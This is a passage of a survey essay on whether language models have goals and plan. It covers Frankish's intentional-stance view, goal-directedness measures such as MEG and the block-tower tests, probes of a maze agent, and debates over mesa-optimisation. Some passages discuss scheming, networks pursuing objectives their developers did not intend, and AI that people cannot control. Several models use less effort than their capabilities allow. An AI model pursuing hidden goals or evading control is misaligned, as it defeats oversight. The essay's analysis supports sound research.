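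A system that passed both parts might still lack a goal in the representational sense, because the test for representations concerns the world in general, not the outcome the system pursues. With its extra rules, the first robot could use a detailed map to get round ridges and open water, even if the map did not show the pole. It would represent its surroundings and reliably reach the pole, but nothing inside it would represent the pole. To show that a system has a goal in both senses, researchers would have to find a state that represents the outcome and show that this state explains the reliable behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* looks for both kinds of evidence in an agent that navigates a grid.

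### A chatbot with one desire

Frankish reaches a firmer verdict by using only the dispositional view. When he asked ChatGPT about the novelist Balzac, it said that Balzac had married in Berdychiv, Ukraine. It also correctly inferred where the bride was that day and which town to visit to see where Balzac married. Frankish argues that nobody could have predicted these answers without crediting the system with the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv. By this standard, language models have many beliefs.

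But he thinks they have only one basic desire, to play what he calls the chat game. The player receives text and must reply cooperatively, by the standards of human conversation. Instructions can change the rules for a session, for example by requiring answers in verse. He compares this to a chess computer, which needs no motive except to play chess. He does not credit language models with a desire to inform or advise anyone, because taking the intentional stance means attributing to a system the desires it ought to have given its needs, and he thinks language models have no needs.

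Frankish also considers whether a language model's goal might be to predict the next word. He rejects this as unhelpful because an observer would have to attribute very detailed beliefs about word sequences to the model before predicting its behaviour, and so would gain nothing over the design stance.

Frankish argues that people are not just playing the chat game, because their speech is connected to a great deal of other behaviour that we can't predict without attributing more desires to them. The same reasoning now applies to agents that edit files and run commands. When the repair agent's edit breaks a test, assuming that it wants all the tests to pass helps us predict its next step. Frankish could call this a temporary desire that serves the chat game, but we would still be relying almost entirely on that temporary desire to make the prediction.

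### Predicting behaviour in new situations

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope defend goal reductionism against goal realism in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). Goal realists hold that a system's goal is something inside it, distinct from its behaviour, that helps produce that behaviour, while goal reductionists hold that talk about goals describes patterns in what the system does. Belrose and Pope argue against the idea that a network has a "goal slot", which holds some outcome while the rest of the network computes how to achieve it. They think this arrangement would be inefficient, and that training is more likely to produce useful behaviour directly.

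Realists and reductionists about goals ask different questions about how a model will behave in new situations. Suppose a model was always helpful in training, where helpful answers also received high ratings. A realist will want to know whether the model was aiming at helpfulness or at high ratings, in order to predict what it will do when the two conflict. A reductionist denies that there has to be such a hidden fact, and would instead study how networks with similar training generalise.

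A realist can point out that the two robots already differed before either reached open water. A reductionist can agree, because a disposition includes what a system would do, and the robots would always have behaved differently at the water's edge. But anyone who had watched them only on flat ice would have had to look inside them to discover the difference. So even if goals are just patterns of behaviour, internal states can be evidence about the parts of the pattern that nobody has observed.

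The reductionist can also fairly reply that the mark on the map predicts the robot's behaviour only in combination with the rest of its machinery. If the steering worked in reverse, the same mark would send the robot away from the pole. Similarly, researchers who find a representation of an outcome in a network can predict little about the network's behaviour until they know how it uses that representation.

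Joe Carlsmith makes a different distinction in *Scheming AIs* (2023), between clean and messy goal-directedness. In a clean system, the goal is separate from a general ability to work out how to achieve goals, so the same ability could serve another goal. In a messy system, goals are mixed with habits and rules of thumb, as they seem to be in people. The distinction is between kinds of system, so a goal reductionist can accept that some systems are clean.

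Suppose the ice has melted and the robots can reach the pole only by boat, which neither has used before. If a clean system had the goal of reaching the pole and knew what boats do, it would probably take one. A messy system might take the boat, keep looking for a crossing, or obey an old rule about avoiding water, depending on which tendency the situation triggered. But messy systems can still be effective. People with mixed motives pursue careers for decades and find ways around new obstacles.

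A prompt can direct the same skills in a current language model to almost any task, which suggests that the model's goals are cleanly separated from its abilities. But its sensitivity to wording, and the competing tendencies that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, suggest that the separation is less clean. This evidence is only behavioural, and a network could respond flexibly to prompts without storing the goal separately from everything else.

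### Whose goal is it?

A goal might belong to the network, to a character the network portrays, or to the agent formed by giving the network instructions and tools. Goldstein and Levinstein think that questions about representation mainly concern the underlying model, while questions about dispositions mainly concern the chatbots built on it. Frankish attributes beliefs and desires to a running copy of the model, but allows that there may be a case for treating each chat session as a separate agent.

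If a model writes a story about a prisoner's failed escape, the aim of escaping belongs to the prisoner, just as the aim of winning belonged to the weak chess player in the earlier example. The character's goal is harder to separate from the network's when the character is a helpful assistant, because the user receives whatever the assistant would write. If the network represents the assistant's aims and writes accordingly, it produces help whether or not helping is its own goal.

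Researchers can test whether a prompted agent has a goal in the dispositional sense by varying the obstacles while keeping the instructions the same. To test whether the network has the goal, they also have to vary the instructions. For instance, they could ask the repair agent to add a fault that makes one test fail, for use in a training exercise. If it did this as reliably as it repairs programs, passing the tests was probably a goal only of the agent instructed to pass them. If it kept fixing the fault, the network would seem to have a tendency of its own to make tests pass. For the representational sense, researchers would need to check whether a state that stands for "all tests pass" still influenced the agent's choices when the instructions called for a failure.

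## How are goals measured in language models, and what do the measurements show?

Researchers usually test whether a system has a goal by checking how well that goal explains its behaviour. Some also look for signs of the goal in the system's activations. In the experiments so far, language models pursued the goals in their instructions fairly consistently, but often with less effort than they were capable of. The evidence from activations is weaker because none of these studies has isolated an internal state that both represents the goal and steers the model towards it.

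### A mouse with two paths

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, build on Dennett's intentional stance. On their definition, a system is goal-directed towards a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) to the extent that assuming it optimises that function predicts its choices. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

MEG_U(π) = max_{π′ ∈ Π_U} E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

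Here π is the system's actual policy, D is each of its decisions, Pa_D is the information a decision depends on, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. Π_U is a set of predictions. For every average utility the system could achieve, it contains the most random policy that achieves it, so the only assumption behind each prediction is how successful the system is. E_π averages over what the system does, and the formula uses the prediction that fits best.

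In their example, a mouse stands between two paths, and there is cheese at the end of one of them. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can tell which. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 90% of the time. The best prediction is then also 90%, whereas random choice would give 50%, so the score is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats

MacDermott and colleagues do the same calculation for a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and get 0.19 nats (a nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms). A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that chooses at random scores 0.

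The score measures how strongly the behaviour supports the goal over chance as an explanation. If the mouse found the cheese in nine trials out of ten, that record is about 40 times as probable for a mouse that heads for cheese 90% of the time as for one that chooses at random. But the score doesn't show whether the mouse seeks or avoids cheese, because a mouse that avoided it 90% of the time would also score 0.37. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative for a system that does worse than chance.

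Every score is relative to the goal being tested. A mouse that always turns right scores 0 for the goal of reaching the cheese and 0.69 for the goal of ending up on the right. Researchers who don't know a system's goal can search a family of utility functions and report the highest score, but they still have to choose which features of the world those functions may depend on.

Easy goals give lower scores. MacDermott and colleagues showed this in a small grid with a cliff along one edge, where they computed the best policy for reaching a goal area and then enlarged the area. The score was 37.8 when the area was one square long, 21.4 for two squares, 16.8 for three and 18.9 for four. More policies succeed when the target is large, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. When the researchers instead searched for the utility function that best fitted the behaviour, the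 score stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always headed for the nearest part of the goal area.

The measure also can't always distinguish a final goal from a means to it. Suppose a system's decisions affect next week's outcome only through tomorrow's situation. If researchers consider every utility function over each, the system will score at least as high for tomorrow's situation as for next week's outcome.

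MacDermott and colleagues did not test language models, and they warn against applying the measure to a model's own text. Any system that always gives the same response to the same input gets the maximum score for producing exactly those responses. To learn anything, researchers would have to measure an effect of the text, such as whether a program works. They would also need to be able to run other policies in the same environment, because records of behaviour alone aren't enough.

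### Ability and effort

A system can fail to reach a goal because it isn't able to or because it doesn't try hard enough. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available capabilities towards a given goal, and measure it as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result with the system's capabilities − random result)

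where each result is an average. A system that makes full use of its capabilities scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.

The two measures can rank the same mice differently. The table uses the mouse's chance of getting the cheese as the result.

| Mouse | MEG for reaching the cheese | GD |
|---|---|---|
| Smells the cheese perfectly and always goes to it | 0.69 | 1 |
| Smells it perfectly and goes to it 90% of the time | 0.37 | 0.8 |
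| Always follows its nose, which is right 70% of the time | 0.08 | 1 |
| Always turns right | 0 | 0 |
| Smells it perfectly and avoids it 90% of the time | 0.37 | −0.8 |

The mouse with the poor nose does as well as its sense of smell allows, so it scores 1 on Everitt and colleagues' measure. Its MEG score is 0.08 if researchers compare its choices with where the cheese is. If they compare them with what the mouse smells, the score is 0.69, because the smell perfectly predicts its choices.

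To apply their measure to language models, Everitt and colleagues set tasks with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model can measure a block as often as it likes, but every reading contains random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. There were four main tasks:

- In Information Gathering, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks.
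- In Cognitive Effort, it knows the heights and has to divide all the blocks into two towers so that the shorter one is as tall as possible.
- In Plan and Execute, it also has to build those towers, while the environment replaces 20% of its actions with random ones and adds a distracting passage from Wikipedia to 20% of its updates.
- The Combined task is the same, except that the model has to measure the blocks first.

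The researchers estimated each model's capabilities by testing the parts of these tasks separately. For Information Gathering, they asked the model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated which two blocks a model with those errors would choose. With four blocks, a random pair averages 15 cm and the best pair 17 cm. If a model's errors would still allow it to average 16.8 cm but its towers average only 16.2 cm, it scores 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67. (The figures for the model are invented.)

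Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most goal-directed. Their scores seemed slightly below 1 on Information Gathering and the Combined task, but the difference was within the margin of error. Most of the other models scored clearly below 1 on at least some tasks. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o could build a specified pair of towers almost perfectly but did no better than other models on Plan and Execute, so their scores for that task were lower.

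The shortfall often came from measuring too little. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once. One reading was 11.32 cm, although no block was taller than 10 cm. The model wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it did not, and the towers it built were not the best possible.

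Other explanations are possible. A long text might have made the models less accurate, but Gemini models usually did better than on the full task when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation. The models might not have known how the steps fitted together, but their written reasoning nearly always described the right approach (after the researchers had added a hint to some of the prompts). It is harder to rule out that the models were poor at deciding how many readings a larger task needs, because the separate tests don't measure that ability. Gemini 1.5 Pro's remark suggests that it knew it should take more readings, but one remark isn't enough to show that all eight models knew this.

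Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it performed well below what its capabilities allowed. Developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, which would conflict with taking many measurements. A low score could then reflect a competing goal rather than a general lack of goals.

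The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which Everitt and colleagues take as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. They found a similar order, with exceptions among the Gemini models, when they counted how many times a model measured a single block and when they tested whether it would rebuild a tower that kept falling. The evidence for a stable property is moderate, because every test used blocks and the main tasks shared several steps. The models are now old, and the researchers left out reasoning models because those models often made up the environment's replies.

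### An agent in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines behavioural tests with probes. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model that anyone can run. It received a text map of a grid showing the walls, its position and a goal square, and chose one step at a time. The researchers used 300 grids, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, with layouts ranging from no obstacles to a full maze. For each grid, they used a search program to find the best moves and let the agent try ten times.

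The agent chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. It made no mistakes on grids without obstacles, but only 66.6% of its moves in the mazes were optimal. The researchers also reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference. The agent therefore probably wasn't relying on a habit such as moving towards one corner, as the ambulance trained on a fixed hospital might.

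When the researchers added a key and a locked door that blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In another grid, with two equally short routes, it picked up a useless key on one of them in 67.3% of runs. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The instructions may also have contributed, because they explained how keys work and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before opening the door.

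To see what the agent represented, the researchers trained probes to identify the contents of each square from the model's activations just before it began to reason. On 11 × 11 grids, a small neural network probe correctly identified 75.7% of squares, and a linear probe 39.1%. The neural network probe placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but was worse at finding walls. Its accuracy fell from about 75% to 60% after the model had reasoned.

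The researchers then used the decoded maps to explain the agent's mistakes. An agent with a wrong map might make a move that is bad in the real grid but right on its map, so they calculated the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the agent's actual moves.

| Grid size | Moves optimal on the true grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes that were optimal on the decoded map |
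|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 57.9% of the mistakes were optimal on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The table gives only limited support for this, because the true grid accounts for the agent's moves at least as well as the decoded map at every grid size. On the largest grids, 61.1% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the true one, almost the same as the proportion of moves wrong on the true grid that were right on the decoded map. Some agreement would also occur by chance, since two of the four possible moves are often optimal in an open grid. A useful control would be to test how many mistakes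 a map with random errors of the same size would explain.

Accuracy was higher when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal than when they used the true grid. They interpret this as planning under uncertainty, but allowing more positions also makes it easier for any move to count as optimal.

Researchers used another probe to predict the agent's next ten moves from the model's activations. The probe got the next move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards. It was better at predicting all of the next five moves before reasoning, when it got them right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak comparison because routes through a grid often repeat the same direction. The activations seem to carry some information about later moves, but not a precise route.

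The two kinds of evidence broadly agree. The agent usually heads for the goal, and its activations contain rough information about where the goal is. But the map was already in the prompt, so the probes may have read information that the model didn't use. The researchers tested this by replacing activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing them at a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Replacing them at every layer changed the move, but only at the positions of the map or just before the answer. Those replacements nearly amount to swapping the map or the final decision, so they don't identify a representation of the goal that guides the agent.

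The researchers also tried hiding parts of the grid until the agent came near them. Both GPT-OSS-20B and the much stronger GPT-5.1 then retraced their steps and walked towards known dead ends. The researchers dropped this version because they couldn't tell whether the models lacked the ability or the goal. Everitt and colleagues designed their measure to separate these two explanations, but applying it here would require separate tests of abilities such as remembering visited squares.

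### What a classifier of goal-directedness may detect

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, try to detect goal-directedness directly from a system's internal features. They compare two ways of picking a policy at random. One is to draw it from all possible policies. The other is to draw a reward function first and then find a policy that does nearly as well as possible on it. The goal-directedness of a policy π₀ is the ratio

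G(π₀) = P(π₀ | drawn by way of a reward function) / P(π₀ | drawn from all policies)

If both methods are equally likely beforehand, a classifier can estimate this ratio. When it gives a probability of 80% that a policy came from a reward function, the ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4. A variant compares ordinary reward functions with sparse ones, which reward only a few situations. Xu and Rivera reason that doing well on sparse rewards requires looking further ahead.

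The first test of the method used 10,000 small artificial environments, each with ten states and four actions. The classifier's most useful clue was whether the policy chose an action that left it in the same state. This makes sense because a policy that stays put for no reason is unlikely to be collecting rewards.

Xu and Rivera fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-2-7B on school mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every token in a solution and others from only one random token. The researchers treated learning from one token as the equivalent of a sparse reward, and trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their activations. They then tested the classifier on models fine-tuned on a different set of mathematics problems. Some of these models had learned from ten tokens, and the classifier correctly placed them between the other two groups.

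The classifier picked up a difference that carries over to new problems, but that difference may be the amount of training. A model that learns from every token receives far more correction than one that learns from a single token, so its activations may have changed more. The comparison with sparse rewards is also doubtful. An agent rewarded only at the end of a game has to choose its earlier moves with the end in mind. The fine-tuned model still receives the correct preceding text and predicts one token, so learning from fewer tokens gives it no extra reason to look ahead.

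Xu and Rivera acknowledge that it is hard to establish which systems are goal-directed, but they argue that their classifiers measure a consistent property. A fairer test would give both groups the same total amount of correction and check whether the models rated as more goal-directed are better at reaching an outcome when obstacles change. Without that evidence, the result shows only that researchers can detect how a model was fine-tuned, not that they can measure its goals.

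### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They begin with three variations on the example of a mouse seeking cheese. In the first, there is no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a strategy as any for getting it. In the second, a stone replaces the mouse. It can't move, so its random behaviour is the same as its best behaviour. In the third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard worry that a definition based on optimal behaviour would count any agent as pursuing whatever it can't affect.

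MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that a system scores zero for a utility function it can't influence, which covers the case where the cheese is missing. If all policies achieve the same utility, the only prediction in Π_U is random choice, so the measure subtracts random choice from itself and gives zero. The stone also scores zero, which Rajcic and Søgaard accept is possible.

They are less sure about the black hole, because the mouse's choices do lead to different positions, and a researcher might say this affects the outcome. But if both paths have the same utility, the same step of the proof applies and the score is still zero. The score could be positive only if the utility also depended on something else, such as how long the mouse survives, and that would be a different goal.

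Rajcic and Søgaard reply that when every behaviour scores zero, zero is also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is true, but it only means that the goal doesn't help predict any of them. The missing cheese example does reveal a different limitation, because a hungry mouse that searches an empty maze seems to be looking for cheese but still scores zero. Putting cheese back in the maze would supply evidence of that goal. MacDermott and colleagues allow for such cases by treating the score as a measure of evidence, so a low score need not mean there is no goal.

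Everitt and colleagues' method gives no score for any of the three examples, although Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that it might handle the stone and the black hole better because it takes the agent's abilities into account. In each example, the best possible result is the same as the random one, so the formula divides zero by zero.

### How finely to describe a goal

A more serious objection is that the same behavior can fit many descriptions of a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheddar may want that piece, any cheddar, any cheese or just food. It may want to eat the cheese now or to keep it for later. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that one can always add another condition to a goal, and that it is hard to say in general whether the system's goal includes that condition.

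Experiments can distinguish between particular descriptions of a goal. If cheddar is the only food in the maze, "reach cheddar" and "reach cheese" predict the same choices and get the same score. Suppose researchers put cheddar at the end of one path and brie at the end of the other, and the mouse takes the cheddar 90% of the time. The score for reaching cheddar is then 0.37, while the score for reaching any cheese is 0, because both paths lead to cheese. A further experiment could test whether the mouse's goal is cheddar or yellow things in general. No set of experiments can exclude every possible description, but the same is true of most scientific claims about causes.

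Rajcic and Søgaard's other objections are about what researchers can compute or find. If two mice watch each other and each bases its choice on what it expects the other to do, calculating the best policy quickly becomes impractical. Different systems may also pursue the same goal by different internal means. To illustrate this, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and then used separate classifiers to try to tell from the networks' weights which task each had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance. The result is weak evidence against looking for goals inside language models, since most such research uses activations, and sorting points into two groups is hardly the kind of goal under debate. They also acknowledge that the kind of classifier they used may explain the failure.

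Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system. They are right that "how goal-directed is this model?" has no single answer, because the answer depends on the goal, the environment, the information the researchers assume the system has, and the behaviour they compare it with. But once these are fixed, two laboratories studying the same mouse should both get 0.37, regardless of their views about mice. In that sense the measure is objective, although relative to a description. The mouse's tendency to take the path with the cheese is also a fact about the mouse.

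Rajcic and Søgaard still accept that the existing measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. As an alternative, they recommend watching how agents behave in realistic simulations and looking for features such as persistence. That might reveal behaviour that can't appear in a simple grid, but researchers would still have to say what an agent was persisting in, which is the same problem of description.

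### Why internal evidence needs behaviour

In *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that researchers can't avoid these problems by looking inside the model, because one internal state may fit several psychological descriptions. Their main example is the difference between believing something and merely accepting it. A defence lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent, and reason from that assumption, without believing it. A probe that found "the client is innocent" in her head wouldn't show whether she believed it or only accepted it. To find out, we would have to see whether she still relied on the claim outside court, or when the practical stakes changed.

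The choice of labels causes a similar problem. Friedman and Duede note that probes of Othello-playing networks gave very different results depending on whether researchers labelled the board by colour or by whose turn it was. So researchers who look for goals in activations also face the question Rajcic and Søgaard raise about behaviour, which is how to describe a goal.

Friedman and Duede apply the same reasoning to desire. On one account they discuss, a system that desires something tends to act in ways it believes will bring that thing about, to notice information relevant to it, and to attend to reasons for having it. Much of this concerns what the system does as its situation changes, so they suspect that complete access to a model's internal states may be neither necessary nor sufficient to show that it has desires.

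Internal evidence can still help predict what a system will do in new situations, as it would have with the two Arctic robots. MacDermott and colleagues' measure covers only situations the system has encountered, and they suggest that understanding its internal workings might show how it would act in others.

The maze agent would be a good test case for combining the two. Researchers could give it the same grids but tell it to reach the goal square, to stay away from it, or to count the walls. If a probe found the square equally well in all three cases, it would be detecting the square's location rather than what the agent was trying to do. A better candidate for a goal would be a state that changed with the instruction and made the agent approach the square when researchers inserted it into a run where the agent had been told to stay away.

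## Where have disputants used the same words in different senses?

Two people can agree about everything a language model does and still argue over whether it plans or has goals. They can find out whether they disagree about anything else by restating their claims without the disputed word. The philosopher David Chalmers describes this method in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), and Yudkowsky recommended a similar exercise in a 2008 essay, *Taboo Your Words*. If they can then find a sentence relevant to their original argument that one accepts and the other rejects, they have a real disagreement. If they can't, they were probably arguing about the word.

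Millière and Buckner point out that researchers bring different, often unstated assumptions about the mind to these debates, and that these assumptions determine which evidence they think is relevant. Two people who agree on what a claim means may therefore still disagree about what would support it.

### "AI doesn't want"

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen (2023) writes that AI "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals", because it isn't alive. He argues that billions of years of evolution prepared animals to fight for survival, whereas AI is math and code that people own and control. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". Drexler's *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025) also begins with evolution, which produced every intelligence people knew before AI and shaped their intuitions about intelligence.

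Yudkowsky and Soares use "want" in the behavioural sense described earlier. In *Learning to Want*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they explain that an AI can want something in this sense without having human-style desires or feelings.

Without "want" or "goal", the two claims are:

- AI systems are not alive and do not have the drives that evolution gave animals.
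- Sufficiently capable AI systems will keep bringing about particular outcomes when things get in the way.

Both claims can be true, as with an aircraft's autopilot, which isn't alive but holds its course in a crosswind. On the same website, *Will AIs have human-like emotions?* recommends predicting a chess program's next move by asking which move is most likely to win, rather than by imagining a human opponent. Andreessen could use that method without retracting anything he says about life or evolution.

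Andreessen still disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether people will keep control of AI. He says people will, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect capable systems to pursue outcomes that nobody chose. This disagreement depends little on whether AI is alive, because a machine doesn't have to be alive to do something its owner can't stop.

Andreessen also complains that people who fear AI offer no testable hypothesis. This objection is stronger against their claims about what a future, more capable system will pursue, which are much harder to test in advance than claims about whether a system keeps bringing about an outcome. Researchers can test the latter by adding obstacles and watching what the system does.

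The writer Alan Jacobs, in notes on the essay, points out that Andreessen himself promises AI tutors with infinite patience and compassion. Andreessen presumably means that the tutors will behave patiently and compassionately, whatever is going on inside them. If so, he is using psychological words the way Yudkowsky and Soares use "want".

### A property of training

*Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, replies more directly to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It acknowledges that they say only that we can reason about AI as though it had desires, but objects that later chapters treat AI as though it really had preferences and acted in its own interest. The post argues that a computer only follows instructions, and that if an AI seems to pursue goals, that is "a property of its training and not evidence of independent agency".

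Restated, the objection is that training explains why a system keeps working towards an outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares can agree, since they too think training produces this behaviour. Soares also worries that training may make a system pursue something other than what its developers intended. Being a property of the system's training would not make this tendency any less harmful.

Commenters on the post asked whether human brains do anything beyond computation. If they don't, following simple instructions at a low level can't rule out desires, or people would have none either. But the post's argument could still hold if "independent agency" means something narrower, such as acting on aims that nobody else gave the system. The post doesn't define the phrase, so it is hard to tell what evidence would count for or against independent agency.

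The blog is right, however, that describing a system as having desires can imply more than the evidence supports. A commenter on Soares's post gives the example of a chess program, which will do nothing to stop you if you flip over the board or refuse to make its moves for it. The commenter argues that if the program counts as wanting to win, we can infer nothing from that about how an AI will behave in the real world. If it doesn't, an AI can make excellent long-term plans without wanting anything.

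Soares had described the same program as wanting checkmate to some degree, because it reaches checkmate whatever moves its opponent makes. He and the commenter agree that the program overcomes legal moves but not interference with the board. A useful claim about what a system wants therefore has to name both the outcome it pursues and the obstacles it overcomes. It should also say under what instructions the system pursues that outcome, and for how long.

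Bau (2026) denies that AI has wants in yet another sense. He argues that AI, however good it becomes at identifying goals and recommending actions, is like a plant growing towards the sun, "a process that optimizes, not a subject that decides". He says people must decide what the world should be like, because they are the ones who live, die and suffer. In effect, he is claiming that an AI's targets have no authority over people. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all of this. They fear that an AI will impose its targets on people without any authority, and Bau concedes the kind of steering that worries them when he compares AI to a plant.

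### Planning a rhyme and planning a tower

When Anthropic announced the couplet result, it presented the question as whether Claude only predicts the next word or ever plans ahead. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reported the finding as contrary to a common view that AI models are merely sophisticated autocomplete machines. Fortune (2025) more cautiously wrote that Claude learns to do some longer-range planning for certain kinds of tasks.

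The view TIME describes is ambiguous. A critic who says a model "only predicts the next word" may mean that it outputs one token at a time, which is true of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The critic may instead mean that the model computes nothing about later words until it reaches them, which the couplet experiment contradicts. Cappelen and Dever call the move from the first claim to the second the "just an X" fallacy, and compare it to inferring that Michael Jordan is just a basketball player because he is a basketball player.

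When Kambhampati says that language models can't plan, he means that they can't produce valid plans for formal problems, so the couplet result doesn't refute him. He recounts in Communications of the ACM that in the summer of 2022 most claims that language models could reason were anecdotal, so he and his colleagues tested GPT-3 on problems from the International Planning Competition.

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that many claims about planning in language models confuse having approximate knowledge about planning with producing executable plans. They describe their position as a reply to both excessive pessimism and excessive optimism.

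Restated without "plan", the claims are:

- Used alone, language models do not reliably produce sequences of actions that are possible and reach the goal.
- Before Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a line of verse, it had an internal state for a word several tokens ahead, and suppressing that state changed the words in between.

The couplet result doesn't affect the claim about sequences, because a model could prepare every rhyme in advance and still try to pick up a block that has another on top of it. Better scores on blocks problems wouldn't confirm the claim about Haiku either.

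How much a failed test counts against planning also depends on what "can plan" means. Cappelen and Dever use the name "performance-existence fallacy" for treating mistakes as evidence that a system lacks a capacity altogether. They point out that children often give irrelevant answers or make things up, and nobody concludes that children have no minds. If "can plan" means "has some process that looks ahead", a low score is only weak evidence against it, and concluding that a model can't plan risks the fallacy. The fallacy doesn't arise if the phrase means "reliably produces valid plans", because a low score on a fair test is then direct evidence against it.

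The two sides can still disagree about how the models arrive at their answers. Kambhampati's suggestion that they retrieve plans and the claim about Haiku are both claims about process. The couplet result shows that one model, in the lines tested, did more than look for a suitable next word at each step, but it gives little reason to think that models resolve conflicts between actions in the same way.

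### Two uses of "mesa-optimisation"

Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimisation" in 2019 for cases where training, itself an optimisation process, produces a network that is also an optimiser. They were especially concerned that the network might search for plans that score well on its own objective, which could differ from the score used in training. In *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald and colleagues used the term for a network setting up a small learning problem during a forward pass and then solving it.

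Researchers trained small transformers to predict sequences of vectors. Within each sequence, a fixed linear rule turned each vector into the next, usually with some noise. The rule differed between sequences, so a network had to infer it from the vectors it had already received.

A sequence of single numbers shows the idea. Suppose the input is 1, 2, 4, 8, and the network has to predict the next number by multiplying the last one by some w. It can look for the w that minimises the total error on the numbers so far:

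L(w) = ½ Σ (sᵢ₊₁ − w sᵢ)²

Here sᵢ is the i-th number. One way to reduce the error is gradient descent, which repeatedly moves w a small distance in the direction that lowers L fastest. Each step adds η Σ sᵢ(sᵢ₊₁ − w sᵢ) to w, where η sets the size of the step. If w starts at 0 and η is 1/30, the first step gives w = 1.4 and a prediction of 11.2. The second gives w = 1.82 and a prediction of 14.56. Further steps bring w closer to 2 and the prediction closer to 16, which are the right answers.

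Von Oswald and colleagues found evidence that their trained networks made predictions in much this way. Early layers combined each item with the one before it, and later layers performed something close to steps of gradient descent. The researchers suggested that a similar process might explain how large language models learn a task from examples in the prompt.

The two papers use "objective" in different senses. The objective that worried Hubinger and colleagues could concern events in the world, whereas L concerns only how well a rule fits the numbers in the input. A network that minimised the wrong version of L, for example by ignoring every second number, might predict badly, but it would have no reason to deceive anyone.

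Stated without the shared term, the 2019 claim is that training could produce a network that looks for ways to achieve something its developers didn't intend. The 2023 claim is that some trained networks fit a small predictive model to their input and use it to predict what comes next. The 2023 result neither confirms nor refutes the 2019 concern, though someone who reads only the titles might think that von Oswald and colleagues had found what Hubinger and colleagues feared.

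It is less clear whether the 2023 networks meet the 2019 definition of an optimiser, which requires an explicitly represented objective. In the example, a simplified attention layer can make the first prediction without calculating L or even w. It adds up 2, 4 and 8, weighting each by the product of the number before it and the current number, then multiplies the total by η to get 336/30, or 11.2. The calculation reduces the error but doesn't have to represent it. Whether someone calls the network an optimiser may therefore depend on whether they count the improvement as a search or insist on explicit representation.

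The 2023 result bears on a different dispute, about whether a forward pass can contain any serious optimisation. Some people doubt that it can, because it has a fixed number of layers. These networks learned to carry out a few steps of an optimisation algorithm within that limit, although the problems were simple and the objective was about prediction.

### Scheming in safety tests

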